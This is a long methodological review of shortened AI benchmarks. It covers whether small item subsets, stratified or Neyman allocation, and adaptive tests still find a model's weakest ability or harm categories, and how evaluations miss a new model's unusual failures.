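The mathematics problems show how specific a failure can be. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about making coffee, 86% of another model's failures came from versions with a single cup of water, where the model made an unnecessary unit conversion. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could repair such failures with targeted training examples, but developers need to know which versions cause the failures before they can write those examples.

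## Do shortened evaluations still find a model's weakest categories?

Developers who want to fix a model's weaknesses need to know where it does badly. When the developers of OLMo 2, an open language model, saw that it was weak in mathematics, they used a set of mathematics problems to help them choose further training data. Liu and colleagues use this example to explain why a shortened benchmark needs to do more than preserve scores and rankings. It could have ranked OLMo 2 correctly and still led its developers to work on the wrong subject.

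This study is the most direct test so far of whether shortened benchmarks show a model's weak areas. It covers abilities, where mistakes are common, rather than rare harmful behaviour, so its exact percentages don't carry over to safety benchmarks. However, some of the reasons the methods miss weak areas also apply to safety benchmarks.

### Comparing categories within one model

Liu and colleagues used eight multilingual benchmarks with 571 to 39,105 items each. A classifier sorted each benchmark's items into 16 to 35 groups by the ability they test. Its labels matched human labels on 87.5% of familiar material and on 80% of a small set of unfamiliar examples.

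Each benchmark had results from 40 to 42 models. The researchers treated about 70% of these as earlier models, with complete results, and the rest as new models. Each method estimated a new model's score in every group from its results on 1%, 5% or 10% of the items. The researchers repeated this with three divisions of the models and five random seeds.

They used two measures of success. For profile alignment, they ranked a single model's categories from strongest to weakest, once by the full benchmark and once by the estimates, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. This correlation does not compare models with one another.

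Weakness recall is the share of a model's three lowest-scoring groups on the full benchmark that are also among its three lowest on the subset. If the three weakest groups are geometry, law and poetry on the full benchmark but geometry, law and history on the subset, recall is two-thirds. Picking three groups at random would give an average recall of about 11% on these benchmarks.

### Good rankings, missed weaknesses

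The table shows how well four of the methods ranked the new models and how many of the weakest groups each method found. DiagAnchor is Liu and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Ranking, 1% of items | Recall, 1% | Ranking, 5% | Recall, 5% | Ranking, 10% | Recall, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.84 | 23% | 0.92 | 36% | 0.94 | 41% |
| Anchor Points | 0.89 | 61% | 0.93 | 62% | 0.93 | 63% |
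| tinyBenchmarks | 0.87 | 58% | 0.93 | 62% | 0.96 | 63% |
| DiagAnchor | 0.84 | 60% | 0.91 | 66% | 0.94 | 72% |

With 10% of the items, random sampling scored 0.94 on ranking the models but found only 41% of their weakest groups (three per model). tinyBenchmarks had the best ranking score, 0.96, but missed slightly more than one of the three groups per model on average.

Random sampling does badly because the overall score uses every item in the sample, while each group's score uses only a few. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark in 11 languages, has 2,750 items in 27 groups. A 10% sample contains 275 items, or about ten per group. If a model answers 60% of the items correctly, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for the overall score and 15 points for a group with ten sampled items. Groups that differ by 5 or 10 points will often be ranked in the wrong order.

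Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks do well with 1% of the items, but running ten times as many raises their recall by less than five percentage points. For tinyBenchmarks, this is because of how Liu and colleagues calculated its group scores. Each score combines the new model's average over all the selected items with the item-response predictions for that group. The average is the same for every group, so the predictions alone determine which groups rank lowest. Those predictions depend on at most 15 estimated abilities. If the new model unexpectedly fails several items in one group, that group's rank falls only if the failures change at least one of these estimates.

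This suggests that much of the recall comes from weaknesses that many models share. A simple check would be to name the three groups on which earlier models did worst, without running anything on the new model, and compare the recall. The study doesn't include this comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the methods reveal about the individual model.

### Correcting predictions with the new model's answers

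DiagAnchor first sets how many items to run from each ability group. Every group gets at least one item if the total is large enough, and larger groups get more. The method then picks items within each group that represent different patterns in the earlier models' results.

It then predicts the new model's results on all the other items:

1. It compares the new model's answers with those of each earlier model and gives more weight to the models that agree with it. On pass-or-fail items, an earlier model that disagrees on 20% of them gets about 37% as much weight as one that disagrees on 10%.
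2. For every item in the benchmark, it calculates the weighted average of the earlier models' results.
3. It matches each item that the new model hasn't answered to the most similar one that it has, again judging by earlier results, and applies the same correction to both.

For item i, matched to item j, the prediction is

aᵢ + (yⱼ − aⱼ)

where a is the weighted average of the earlier models' results and y is the new model's actual result. Suppose the averages are 0.8 for item i and 0.7 for item j. If the new model fails item j, the prediction for item i drops to 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. If it passes, the formula gives 1.1, which the method cuts to 1. A single wrong answer can therefore lower the predictions for many similar items.

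With 10% of the items, this method raised weakness recall to 72%, nine percentage points above the best competing method. With 5%, the lead was about four points. Profile alignment improved more, from 0.78 to 0.90 with 10% of the items and from 0.69 to 0.84 with 5%. Ranking correlation was about 0.02 below the best method's at both sizes, which seems a good tradeoff for a developer looking for weaknesses.

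At 1%, DiagAnchor had the best profile alignment, but Anchor Points found slightly more of the weakest groups and ranked the models clearly better (0.89 against 0.84).

Liu and colleagues also ran the same selected items without the predictions, using only weighted averages of the new model's answers. Recall fell from 60% to 39% with 1% of the items, and from 72% to 67% with 10%. The new model's apparent strengths and weaknesses therefore depend more on other models' results when the test is shorter.

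Recall also varied widely between benchmarks. With 10% of the items, DiagAnchor found 91% of the weakest groups on M3Exam, which has 39,105 exam questions, but only 47% on S-AlpacaEval, which has 4,580 open-ended requests. A judge model scores the responses on S-AlpacaEval, as on many safety benchmarks. This may partly explain the low recall, although it reached 67% on another benchmark with open-ended responses and a judge model.

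Most of DiagAnchor's advantage seems to depend on knowing in advance which categories to examine. When Liu and colleagues regrouped the same selected items and predictions by language instead of ability, DiagAnchor's recall with 10% of the items was 64%, only about one point above the best competing method. In a safety evaluation organised by type of harm, it could therefore be much less help in finding a weakness that has no category of its own, such as one specific to a language or a style of request.

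The researchers did not test whether the differences between methods were statistically significant. They advise against replacing full or human evaluation with such subsets when the stakes are high.

### Six prompts for 314 categories

The shortest tests of safety benchmarks use far fewer items than this. On AIR-Bench 2024, Spagliardi and colleagues needed only six adaptively chosen prompts to rank models at 0.91. Those six prompts can cover at most 2% of the benchmark's 314 narrow categories, and their 38-prompt test can cover at most 12%.

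Using the benchmark's 45 broader categories helps only partly. Six prompts can cover at most 13% of them. If the categories were equally large, 38 random prompts would cover about 26 on average, usually with one or two prompts each.

Anything an evaluator concludes about the other categories is a prediction based on other models. Spagliardi and colleagues' item-response model would allow only a very limited prediction, because it describes each language model by a single ability. An evaluator could use it to calculate an expected harm rate for each of the 314 categories, but two language models with the same estimated ability would get identical rates in every category, so the calculation can't show that a model has an unusual weakness.

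A shortened evaluation that predicts a model's results from those of other models can show a weakness that many models share. In their 2024 tests with AIR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues found that most models would decide whether a fictional person qualified for a loan without warning against using the answer in practice. Within the self-harm category, models generally refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders. Predictions based on those models' results would reproduce both patterns for a similar new model, even if the evaluator ran no prompts on loans or self-harm.

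*LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) proposes another way to shorten benchmarks. It warns that heavy pruning may leave out rare but important capabilities, and that this is a particular concern for safety evaluation.

### The case for mapping weaknesses from a few anchors

Vivek and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that a dozen anchor points are enough to gauge where a model is likely to fail. They predict a new model's confidence on each of the other items from its confidence on that item's anchor point, using a line fitted to earlier models' confidence on the two. They also draw a map that places items close together if models' results on them are correlated, so that predicted failures show up as weak regions.

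They tried this on SST-2, 872 sentences from film reviews that a model labels as positive or negative. They built the map from 60 earlier models and ran a new one, Falcon-7B, on 30 anchor points. The predicted labels for the other 842 sentences matched Falcon-7B's actual labels 92% of the time, and the predicted weak regions largely matched the real ones.

A broader test used ten earlier models to predict the answers of 77 others on six language tasks. Averaging the earlier models' predictions, without running the new model, matched its answers 60% of the time. Running the new model on ten anchor points raised this to 80%, so its own answers added a good deal of information. The map can also distinguish models with different weaknesses. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the same 30 anchor points gave 89% agreement for one model and 76% for another, although the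 two were weak in different regions.

This is good evidence that anchor points can reveal an individual model's weaknesses when those weaknesses follow patterns found in earlier models. For example, if several earlier models failed the same group of weapons prompts in a safety benchmark while others passed them all, a new model's failure on one of these prompts would suggest that it may fail the others.

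The predictions are inaccurate when the new model follows a different pattern from the earlier models. One SST-2 sentence describes film characters whom the reviewer likes but also pities. Among models that answered from a written prompt, those more confident in the right label for other sentences tended to be less confident in the right label for this one. Models from the older BERT family, which the researchers had trained on the task, didn't show this trend, so a line fitted to one kind of model would predict the other poorly.

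High average agreement can also hide failures concentrated in a few items. The 92% figure leaves about 67 wrong predictions among 842 sentences. Some of these belong to the small group of items that the anchor points represented badly at every subset size. Vivek and colleagues acknowledge this risk to minority subsets and say they don't aim to replace large benchmarks.

Agreement would be even less informative on a safety benchmark. Model B from the running example responds safely to 990 of 1,000 prompts, so a prediction that it always responds safely would agree with its actual results 99% of the time but identify none of its ten failures.

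### Do models share their weak harm categories?

Predicting a model's results in untested categories is reasonable if models tend to be weak on the same kinds of harm, but the evidence from safety benchmarks that they do is mixed.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of 16 models, varying the sampling settings. The prompts were attempts to get around the models' safeguards, covering 18 kinds of harm in ten languages. A factor analysis found one dominant trait. Its eigenvalue, a measure of how much of the variation it accounts for, was 7.4 times that of the next trait. Models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others. This supports the idea that a few prompts can provide some information about many categories. On a second benchmark the ratio was only 3.3, which the researchers call borderline.

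But a dominant trait mainly describes how safe a model is overall. A model's weakest categories depend on the differences that remain after accounting for overall safety. The models in this study agreed only moderately on which categories were hardest, with a Kendall's W of 0.465 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical orderings). This corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.45 between two models' orderings.

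The same study found opposite language weaknesses in GPT and Grok models. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would suggest. Grok models failed most in English, where 22.0% of their responses were unsafe, and least in Bengali, at 12.3%. An evaluator who used GPT results to predict Grok's weakest language would probably have chosen the wrong one.

On HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each of seven kinds of harm. Most of the correlations among the six kinds other than copyright were between 0.65 and 0.85. Copyright's correlations with the others were only 0.34 to 0.64. Even with a correlation of 0.75, knowing a model's ability on one kind of harm would reduce the typical error in predicting its ability on another by only about a third.

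Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall ability to refuse harmful requests. The two groups still differed on 13 of 398 prompts. When the researchers matched models by their ability on the same type of request, such as direct requests or requests for copyrighted text, the groups differed on only one prompt. Predictions may therefore work better within a category than across the whole benchmark. Part of the improvement may be circular, though, because the researchers estimated the narrower abilities from the same prompts they were checking.

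*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested models on Chinese safety questions and found both shared and individual weaknesses. Several models struggled with sexual and vulgar content when attackers reworded the requests, but the models' ranking varied by category. Predictions based on earlier models would probably identify the categories where weakness is common but miss some weaknesses unique to one model.

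### Measuring recall when harm is rare

No published study appears to have measured weakness recall on a safety benchmark. Even the agent-memory study by Jiang and colleagues measured how well subsets find the least safe models, not how well they find each model's worst type of risk.

Liu and colleagues' measures would need some changes for this purpose. Model B has one bad category and 19 with no failures, so two of its "three weakest" categories would be arbitrary choices from the 19 tied at zero. A more useful measure would count how many of the categories above a set harm rate, such as 5%, in the full evaluation are also above it in the subset.

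A more serious problem is that profile alignment is undefined when all of a model's categories have the same score, and Liu and colleagues leave undefined values out of their averages. In the running example, 35% of random samples of 100 prompts contain none of model B's failures. If the evaluator uses only the observed results, every category in those samples ties at 100% safe, so the average would leave out exactly the samples that missed the bad category completely.

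Rare failures can also make a bad category easier to recognise. The sample contains at least one of model B's failures 65% of the time, and the bad category is then the only one with an unsafe response. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, evaluators had to compare many groups that each contained mistakes. Random sampling's recall on safety benchmarks could therefore be higher or lower than the 41% in that experiment.

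DiagAnchor's corrections would probably help less with rare harm. When almost every model passes almost every prompt, the new model agrees about equally often with all the earlier ones. An earlier model that disagrees with it on 3% of the selected prompts gets 82% as much weight as one that disagrees on 1%, so the starting prediction is close to a plain average of the earlier models' results. If nearly all of them passed the prompts in model B's bad category, the method would predict safe responses there unless one of the few prompts it ran produced a failure.

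The full benchmark must also contain enough prompts in each category to establish which ones are weak. Liu and colleagues didn't use their classifier's 227 finer groups because many contained too few items. AIR-Bench's narrow categories have the same problem. A recall test would be more reliable with AIR-Bench's 45 broader categories, which average about 127 prompts each, but it could overlook a weakness in a single narrow category.

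## Does sampling from every harm category solve the problem?

Stratified sampling draws a set number of prompts from each category instead of sampling from the whole pool. It helps short tests of ability find a model's weak areas. Liu and colleagues found that a random 10% sample identified 41% of a model's weakest ability groups, while a random sample drawn group by group identified 57%. But harmful responses are usually much rarer than wrong answers, so a few prompts from the right category can easily miss them.

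### The running example, category by category

An evaluator who can run 100 of the 1,000 prompts in the running example can take five from each of the 20 categories. All ten of model B's failures are among the 50 prompts of one category. The chance that the five prompts from that category all get safe responses is

40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46 ≈ 0.31

A simple random sample of 100 misses B's failures 35% of the time, so stratifying lowers the miss rate by only four percentage points. The gain is small because a random sample already includes five prompts from the bad category on average and omits the category only about 0.4% of the time.

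| Prompts in all | Prompts per category | Random sample misses (either model) | Stratified sample misses model A | Stratified sample misses model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 35% | 35% | 31% |
| 200 | 10 | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| 300 | 15 | 3% | 3% | 2% |

Running more prompts helps far more than rearranging them. Stratifying does nothing for model A, whose failures are spread over ten categories.

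Five prompts are also too few to estimate precisely how many prompts in a category fail. If one of the five gets an unsafe response, the 95% confidence interval for the number of failing prompts in the category runs from 1 to 34 out of 50.

### Dividing the prompts among unequal categories

Categories in real benchmarks often differ in size, so the evaluator has to decide how many prompts each one gets. Suppose category h contains N_h of the benchmark's N prompts, there are H categories, and the evaluator can run n prompts. The common rules for n_h, the number of prompts from category h, are:

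- Proportional allocation: n_h = n × N_h/N
- Equal allocation: n_h = n/H
- Power allocation: n_h ∝ N_h^β, with β between 0 (equal) and 1 (proportional)
- Neyman allocation: n_h ∝ N_h × S_h, where S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) and p_h is the category's harm rate

To estimate the overall harm rate, the evaluator multiplies each category's observed rate by N_h/N and adds the results. Without these weights, equal allocation would give small categories too much influence.

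The last rule, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, makes the overall estimate as precise as possible for a given number of prompts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives both this rule and proportional allocation by minimizing Σ a_h/n_h with a fixed total number of prompts, which makes n_h proportional to √a_h. Setting a_h to N_h²S_h² gives Neyman allocation. Leaving out S_h gives proportional allocation, which suits an evaluator who doesn't know how much results vary within each category.

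Neither rule is designed to find failures. Equal allocation gives the lowest average miss probability if any category could be the bad one and the failure rate would be the same in each case. Moving a prompt from a heavily sampled category to a thinly sampled one lowers the second category's miss probability by more than it raises the first's.

In this invented example, an evaluator has 120 prompts to divide among three categories. A new model fails 10% of the prompts in the smallest category, where earlier models never failed.

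| Category | Prompts in benchmark | Earlier models' harm rate | Proportional | Power (β = 0.5) | Equal | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 | 10% | 77 | 60 | 40 | 99 |
| Medium | 400 | 2% | 34 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Small | 100 | 0% | 9 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Chance of missing the new failure | | | 37% | 10% | 0.4% | 100% |

The available evidence, which comes from ability tests, also favours allocations closer to equal. With 5% of the items, Liu and colleagues' method found 62% of the weakest groups under proportional weights and 70% under equal weights. Equal weights raised the average error in the overall score only slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2 percentage points. *FailureScope* (2026), a study of how to diagnose model weaknesses, found equal allocation slightly better with 100 or more tasks, because it avoids under-sampling small groups.

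### Why Neyman allocation neglects quiet categories

Neyman allocation depends on harm rates that the evaluator doesn't know. If the evaluator knew model B's true rates, the rule would correctly assign every prompt to the one category with failures. If the evaluator instead uses rates from earlier models that never failed in that category, its estimated standard deviation, S_h, is zero and it gets no prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues' method has the same effect on individual prompts because it discards those on which earlier models all agreed.

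A pilot test of the new model doesn't reliably fix this. In a category with a 2% harm rate, a pilot of ten prompts shows no failures 82% of the time. The estimated S_h is then zero, so the category gets no further prompts and the estimate is never corrected.

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) simulated five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%. Using pilot results directly in Neyman's formula gave an overall estimate with 4 to 38 times the squared error of the ideal allocation, compared with 1.4 to 1.5 times for equal allocation. On real data from a classifier of online comments, this ratio for the pilot method grew from 1.3 with 100 labels to 15.7 with 2,000.

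Their own method draws a plausible variance for each group from the range the data still allow. A group with few results has a wide range, so it keeps getting chances to be sampled. In the simulation, this kept the squared error within about 15% of the ideal. But the method still aims to make one average precise, and Morikawa and colleagues warn that it can give few prompts to groups that matter for safety. They recommend a minimum quota for each group.

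Another option is to add a constant to S_h. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied weak ability groups) uses 0.75. Since S_h can't exceed 0.5, a category with no variation then gets at least 60% as many prompts as any other category of the same size. In the example with three categories, the small one would get seven prompts instead of none, slightly fewer than under proportional allocation.

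### Covering a category without testing it properly

An evaluation can claim full coverage with only one prompt from each category. In the running example, such a sample has 20 prompts and misses model B's failures 80% of the time.

Even a full benchmark may have too few prompts per category. AIR-Bench 2024, for example, has only about 18 in each of its 314 narrow categories. Running them all finds every failure in the benchmark, provided the model's responses are consistent. But suppose the 18 prompts are sampled from a wider class of requests, of which the model fails 5%. The miss-probability formula gives a 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 40% chance that all 18 responses are safe. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 prompts per category, or about 18,500 in all, more than three times the size of the benchmark.

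The true miss probability is probably higher, because the prompts are related. Zeng and colleagues wrote five to ten base prompts for each category and had a language model rewrite each one twice, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority. Eighteen prompts could therefore come from only six base prompts. If a model responds the same way to all three versions of each prompt, the miss probability rises from 40% to 74%. But the rewrites are meant to get past safeguards, so some models will respond to them differently.

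Sampling from broader categories takes fewer prompts but can miss failures confined to one narrow category. Sampling 59 prompts from each of AIR-Bench's 45 broader categories takes 2,655 in total, less than half the benchmark. But each broader category contains about seven narrow ones. If the model fails on 5% of requests in just one of those, its harm rate in the broader category is about 0.7%, and a sample of 59 prompts will show no failures about 66% of the time.

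### Borrowing information from other categories

When a category has few results, an analyst can combine them with results from elsewhere. The crudest way is to merge categories. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that analysts often drop very small groups or merge them into a mixed category such as "other".

Partial pooling is less drastic. It moves each category's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the category has fewer results, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains for language-model evaluations. If η is the weight on the category's own results,

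pooled estimate = η × category's observed rate + (1 − η) × overall rate

Suppose the overall harm rate is 1%, and the analyst gives that average the same weight as 20 prompts. With five prompts from model B's bad category, η is 5/25 = 0.2. If one of the five fails, the observed rate is 20%, which matches the true rate, but the pooled estimate is only 4.8%, so the category would pass a 5% limit.

Pooling can still be more accurate on average. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the condition under which it reduces the expected squared error for a particular group:

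(1 − η)² × (true rate − overall rate)² < (1 − η²) × v

where v is the variance of the group's own estimate. For model B's bad category, the condition holds with five prompts and fails with ten. With five, the raw estimate is so erratic that the pooled one is closer on average, despite being much too low. An auditor checking whether any category exceeds a limit would care more about the underestimate.

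Medical trials face the same problem when a drug works for most groups of patients but not all. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated a trial with one subgroup in which the drug had no effect. The 95% interval from the overall result contained that subgroup's true effect only 15% of the time. One form of partial pooling raised this to 93%, and it identified the subgroup with the worst result 63% of the time, compared with 51% for separate estimates. So moderate pooling can help find an outlier, probably because it stops small, noisy groups from looking like the worst. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) caution in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* that borrowing information between patient groups can bias estimates and increase error rates. Reporting the raw counts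 beside the pooled estimates would at least let readers see that one prompt in five failed.

### Many categories produce many false alarms

An evaluator who tests each category separately will also find problems that aren't there. As *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) points out, the expected number of false positives is the number of tests times the significance level. At the usual 5% level, 314 tests would produce about 16 false positives even if no category differed from the others.

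The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which makes real differences harder to detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample by 2.11. By the same formula, correcting for 314 comparisons would multiply it by about 2.7, on a benchmark whose categories are too small even without the correction.

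Correcting for multiple comparisons can leave even a large difference between models statistically insignificant. In MemRiskBench, Jiang and colleagues' benchmark for agents with memory, the smallest of the five models passed 1 of 24 episodes on leaking information between users, while the best passed 10. That difference has a p-value of 0.004 on its own, but after correction for 50 such comparisons, the smallest p-value in the whole set was 0.22.

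The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results, rather than the chance of any false alarm. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) studies audits that test many combinations of personal attributes. In its tests on simulated data with planted effects, Benjamini–Hochberg detected more of the effects than Bonferroni but raised many more false alarms. Variants of two published audit methods did far worse. They flagged something in every dataset without planted effects, and only about 1% of their flags were correct.

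These corrections matter for claims such as "this model is worse on privacy than on fraud". They matter less for finding failures, because one confirmed unsafe response shows that a failure exists, however many categories the evaluator searched. False alarms in that search come from the judge's errors. If the judge flags 1% of safe responses, a model that gives only safe responses would get about 57 flags on AIR-Bench, which a person could read in an afternoon.

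### A test in which stratified sampling did worse

Jiang and colleagues compared stratified and random sampling on MemRiskBench, which they released in September 2026. They used each method 1,000 times to draw 24 of the 120 episodes, then checked how many of the two "high-risk" models each subset identified. The stratified subsets always covered all five types of risk, but they identified 34.5% of the high-risk models on average, compared with 60.0% for random subsets.

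This is weak evidence that guaranteed coverage made detection worse, because "high-risk" only means being among the two lowest-scoring models of five. Adding up the published results for each risk gives 78 passes for the second-lowest model and 81 for the third-lowest. In a subset of 24 episodes, the expected difference is 0.6 of an episode, so telling the two apart is largely luck. The 95% range across subsets was therefore wide, from none to both of the high-risk models detected with random sampling and from none to one with stratified sampling.

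The stratified figure is also suspiciously low. Picking two of the five models at random would identify 40% of the high-risk ones on average. Stratified sampling did worse than that, even though its rankings have a correlation of 0.70 with the full benchmark's. The program's handling of ties may explain this.

The paper is also inconsistent. The text reports that stratified subsets missed at least one high-risk model half the time, but the published range implies that they did so at least 97% of the time. The text also says that a baseline that clusters episodes by features of their logs missed half of the high-risk models, but the results table shows that it found both. If the table is right, this baseline matches the researchers' own selector on every measure, even though they designed the selector to maximize most of them.

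The pass counts for each risk are more useful here than the detection scores. Three of the models each broke an explicit instruction in 2 of the 24 episodes that test for this. A stratified subset covers this risk with at most five of those episodes, and even five would miss both of a model's failures 62% of the time.

### Weighting by severity

An evaluator might reasonably give more prompts to categories where a failure would do more harm. Suppose weapons gets five times the weight of each of the other 19 categories in the running example. Out of 100 prompts, weapons then gets about 21 and most other categories get four. If weapons is model B's bad category, the miss probability falls from 31% to 0.2%. If the bad category is one of those with four prompts, it rises to 40%.

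*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) uses both severity and earlier results to choose which scenario to run next. It uses 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline-booking scenarios. Fixed rules gave each scenario an impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an action the agent can't undo. Before each trial, the method draws a plausible failure rate for every scenario given the results so far, multiplies it by the impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product.

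With 50 trials, this method reached 86% of the highest possible total of impact-weighted failures, compared with 25% when trials were spread evenly. It used under 3% of its trials on the 24 scenarios that never failed in the recordings, compared with 34% for the even spread.

However, the total counts every failed trial, so rerunning a scenario already known to fail keeps adding to the score. Failures also weren't rare, since the published cost figures imply that spreading trials evenly produced about 22 failures in 50 trials. The result is good evidence that the method concentrates on severe, frequent failures, but little evidence that it would find a failure that occurs once in a hundred trials. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that finding more failures doesn't mean finding more kinds of failure, and that nobody should treat a scenario with few trials as verified safe. The impact scores can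 also be wrong, and the method will then neglect scenarios that deserve attention.

### A thin first pass, then a closer look

A two-stage design runs a few prompts in every category, then uses the rest in categories where a failure appears. In the running example, an evaluator could run three prompts per category, 60 in all, and keep 40 in reserve. The first pass misses model B's failures 50% of the time, compared with 31% for five prompts per category. If the evaluator stops when the first pass finds no failures, the design uses fewer prompts but finds fewer failures.

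The evaluator can avoid this loss by using the reserve for two more prompts per category whenever the first pass is clean. Every category then has five prompts, and the overall miss probability is again 31%. The benefit comes in the other half of cases, when the first pass finds a failure. The evaluator can then run 40 more prompts in that category, for a total of 43 out of 50, and learn almost exactly how often the model fails there.

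The reserve may go to the wrong category, though. If the model also has a few scattered failures, like model A's, one of those may use up the extra prompts, and the seriously bad category would get none beyond its first three. False flags from the judge have the same effect, so someone should read the flagged responses before the second stage begins.

To discover new problems, it is better to use the reserve on categories that have shown no failures so far, since the evaluator already knows the others have problems. Someone who wants both discovery and measurement needs more prompts. For model B, running ten prompts per category, and then the remaining 40 in any category with a confirmed failure, takes 240 prompts in the 92% of cases where the first pass finds the problem, and misses the problem in the other 8%.

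## What happens when a new model fails in a way earlier models did not?

Any method that uses earlier models' results to choose prompts assumes that the next model's failures will follow a similar pattern. In item response theory, for example, each prompt's difficulty and discrimination have to carry over to the new model. If this assumption is wrong, a short test can make the new model look safe, with no sign that it missed any failures.

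These methods assume that new models behave much like earlier ones, but *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* finds that this assumption doesn't generalize well in practice. Its remedy, TailoredBench, first runs a few items on the new model to find the earlier models that respond most like it, then uses those models to choose the remaining items. This may not help much with finding weaknesses. In tests by Liu and colleagues, TailoredBench found 63% of a model's weakest ability groups with 10% of the items, the same share as ordinary anchor points.

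### A newly unsafe model, step by step

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts in 20 equal categories, and 40 earlier models all passed the same 300 prompts, including all 50 requests for help with fraud. A developer then fine-tunes a model that failed ten scattered prompts. The fine-tuned model still fails those ten and also fails 30 of the fraud prompts, so its harm rate rises from 1% to 4%.

Both safety studies would discard the 300 unanimous prompts before choosing a subset. Neither an anchor-point subset nor an adaptive test could then include any of the 30 new failures. The model responds to all the remaining prompts as it did before fine-tuning, so its estimated harm rate doesn't change.

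A method that clusters prompts by earlier results could keep the unanimous ones. Their columns in the response matrix are identical, so they might form a single cluster, with one anchor point that counts for 30% of the score. The choice of anchor among the 300 prompts is arbitrary, so there is a 10% chance that it is one of the 30 that the model now fails. The estimated harm rate rises by 30 percentage points if it is, and doesn't change otherwise. On average, the estimated rise matches the true rise of three points, but any single estimate is either three points too low or 27 points too high.

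An adaptive test that kept the unanimous prompts in its pool would still avoid selecting them. Suppose a fraud prompt has a fitted difficulty of −4 and a discrimination of 1, and the model's ability is 2. The predicted chance of a safe response is 99.75%, and a prompt with a difficulty of 2 gives about 100 times as much information about the model's ability. Even if the evaluator added a fraud prompt that the model failed, the failure would lower the ability estimate by only about 0.05 in a test with a total information of 20, which is less than a quarter of the standard error.

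| Evaluation | Chance of seeing at least one of the 30 new failures |
|---|---|
| Anchor points or adaptive test, unanimous prompts removed | 0% |
| Adaptive test of 100 prompts, unanimous prompts kept | close to 0% |
| Clustering by earlier results, unanimous prompts kept | 10% |
| 100 random prompts | 96% |
| Five random prompts from each category | 99% |

The example is extreme because no earlier model failed any of the 30 prompts. But models that look alike on a short test can still differ on many prompts. In the 41 pairs that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not tell apart with a 40-prompt test, the two models' responses typically received different scores on 1,052 of the roughly 5,000 prompts. Some of these differences are noise, since one of the benchmarks uses a judge so sensitive that a model's scores typically changed on 25% of that benchmark's items when it was tested again.

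### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested what happens when new models differ from earlier ones. They compared 11 methods on 19 ability benchmarks, each with complete results from at least 84 models. In one experiment they split the models into earlier and new ones at random, as most studies do. In the other they treated the weakest half as the earlier models and the strongest 30% as the new ones. The table shows the average error in the estimated score, in percentage points.

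| Method | Random split, 50 items | Stronger new models, 50 items | Stronger new models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

The regression methods learn from earlier models how to convert results on the chosen items into a full score. They were the most accurate on familiar kinds of models and by far the least accurate on stronger ones. Running four times as many items barely improved their accuracy, because the extra items didn't correct the relationship the regression had learned. tinyBenchmarks lost much less accuracy, but it no longer had an advantage over a plain average of random items.

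A random split therefore gives little idea of how a method will perform on an unfamiliar model, and both safety studies used random splits. The size of the error may be different for safety, though, because Zhang and colleagues tested new models that were better overall, whereas a newly unsafe model is worse, perhaps in only one category. Bowyer and colleagues found that their method overestimated the weakest models. On a safety benchmark, that error would make an unsafe model look safer than it is.

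Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each new model was to the earlier ones. Their measure corrects for agreement by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when nearly every response is safe. If two models each fail ten of 1,000 prompts and have no failures in common, they agree on 98% of the prompts. Chance alone would produce 98.02% agreement, so their similarity is about −0.01. If they failed the same ten prompts, their similarity would be 1. Errors tended to be larger for models with low similarity under almost every method except the plain random average.

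Liu and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They set aside the ten newest models in their collection and predicted each one's strengths and weaknesses from 25 to 27 earlier models, excluding other checkpoints of the same model. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings of a model's ability groups was 0.87 with 10% of the items and 0.82 with 5%, compared with 0.90 and 0.84 under random splits. The method's lead in finding the weakest groups shrank more, from 9.0 to 4.8 percentage points with 10% of the items and from 3.9 to 1.8 with 5%.

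The two experiments probably differ because a newer model may behave much like an older one, while Zhang and colleagues deliberately separated weak models from strong ones. Liu and colleagues' method also adjusts its predictions to the new model's answers. They acknowledge that release dates don't measure how much behaviour has changed, and that they have not established whether their method works across very different model families.

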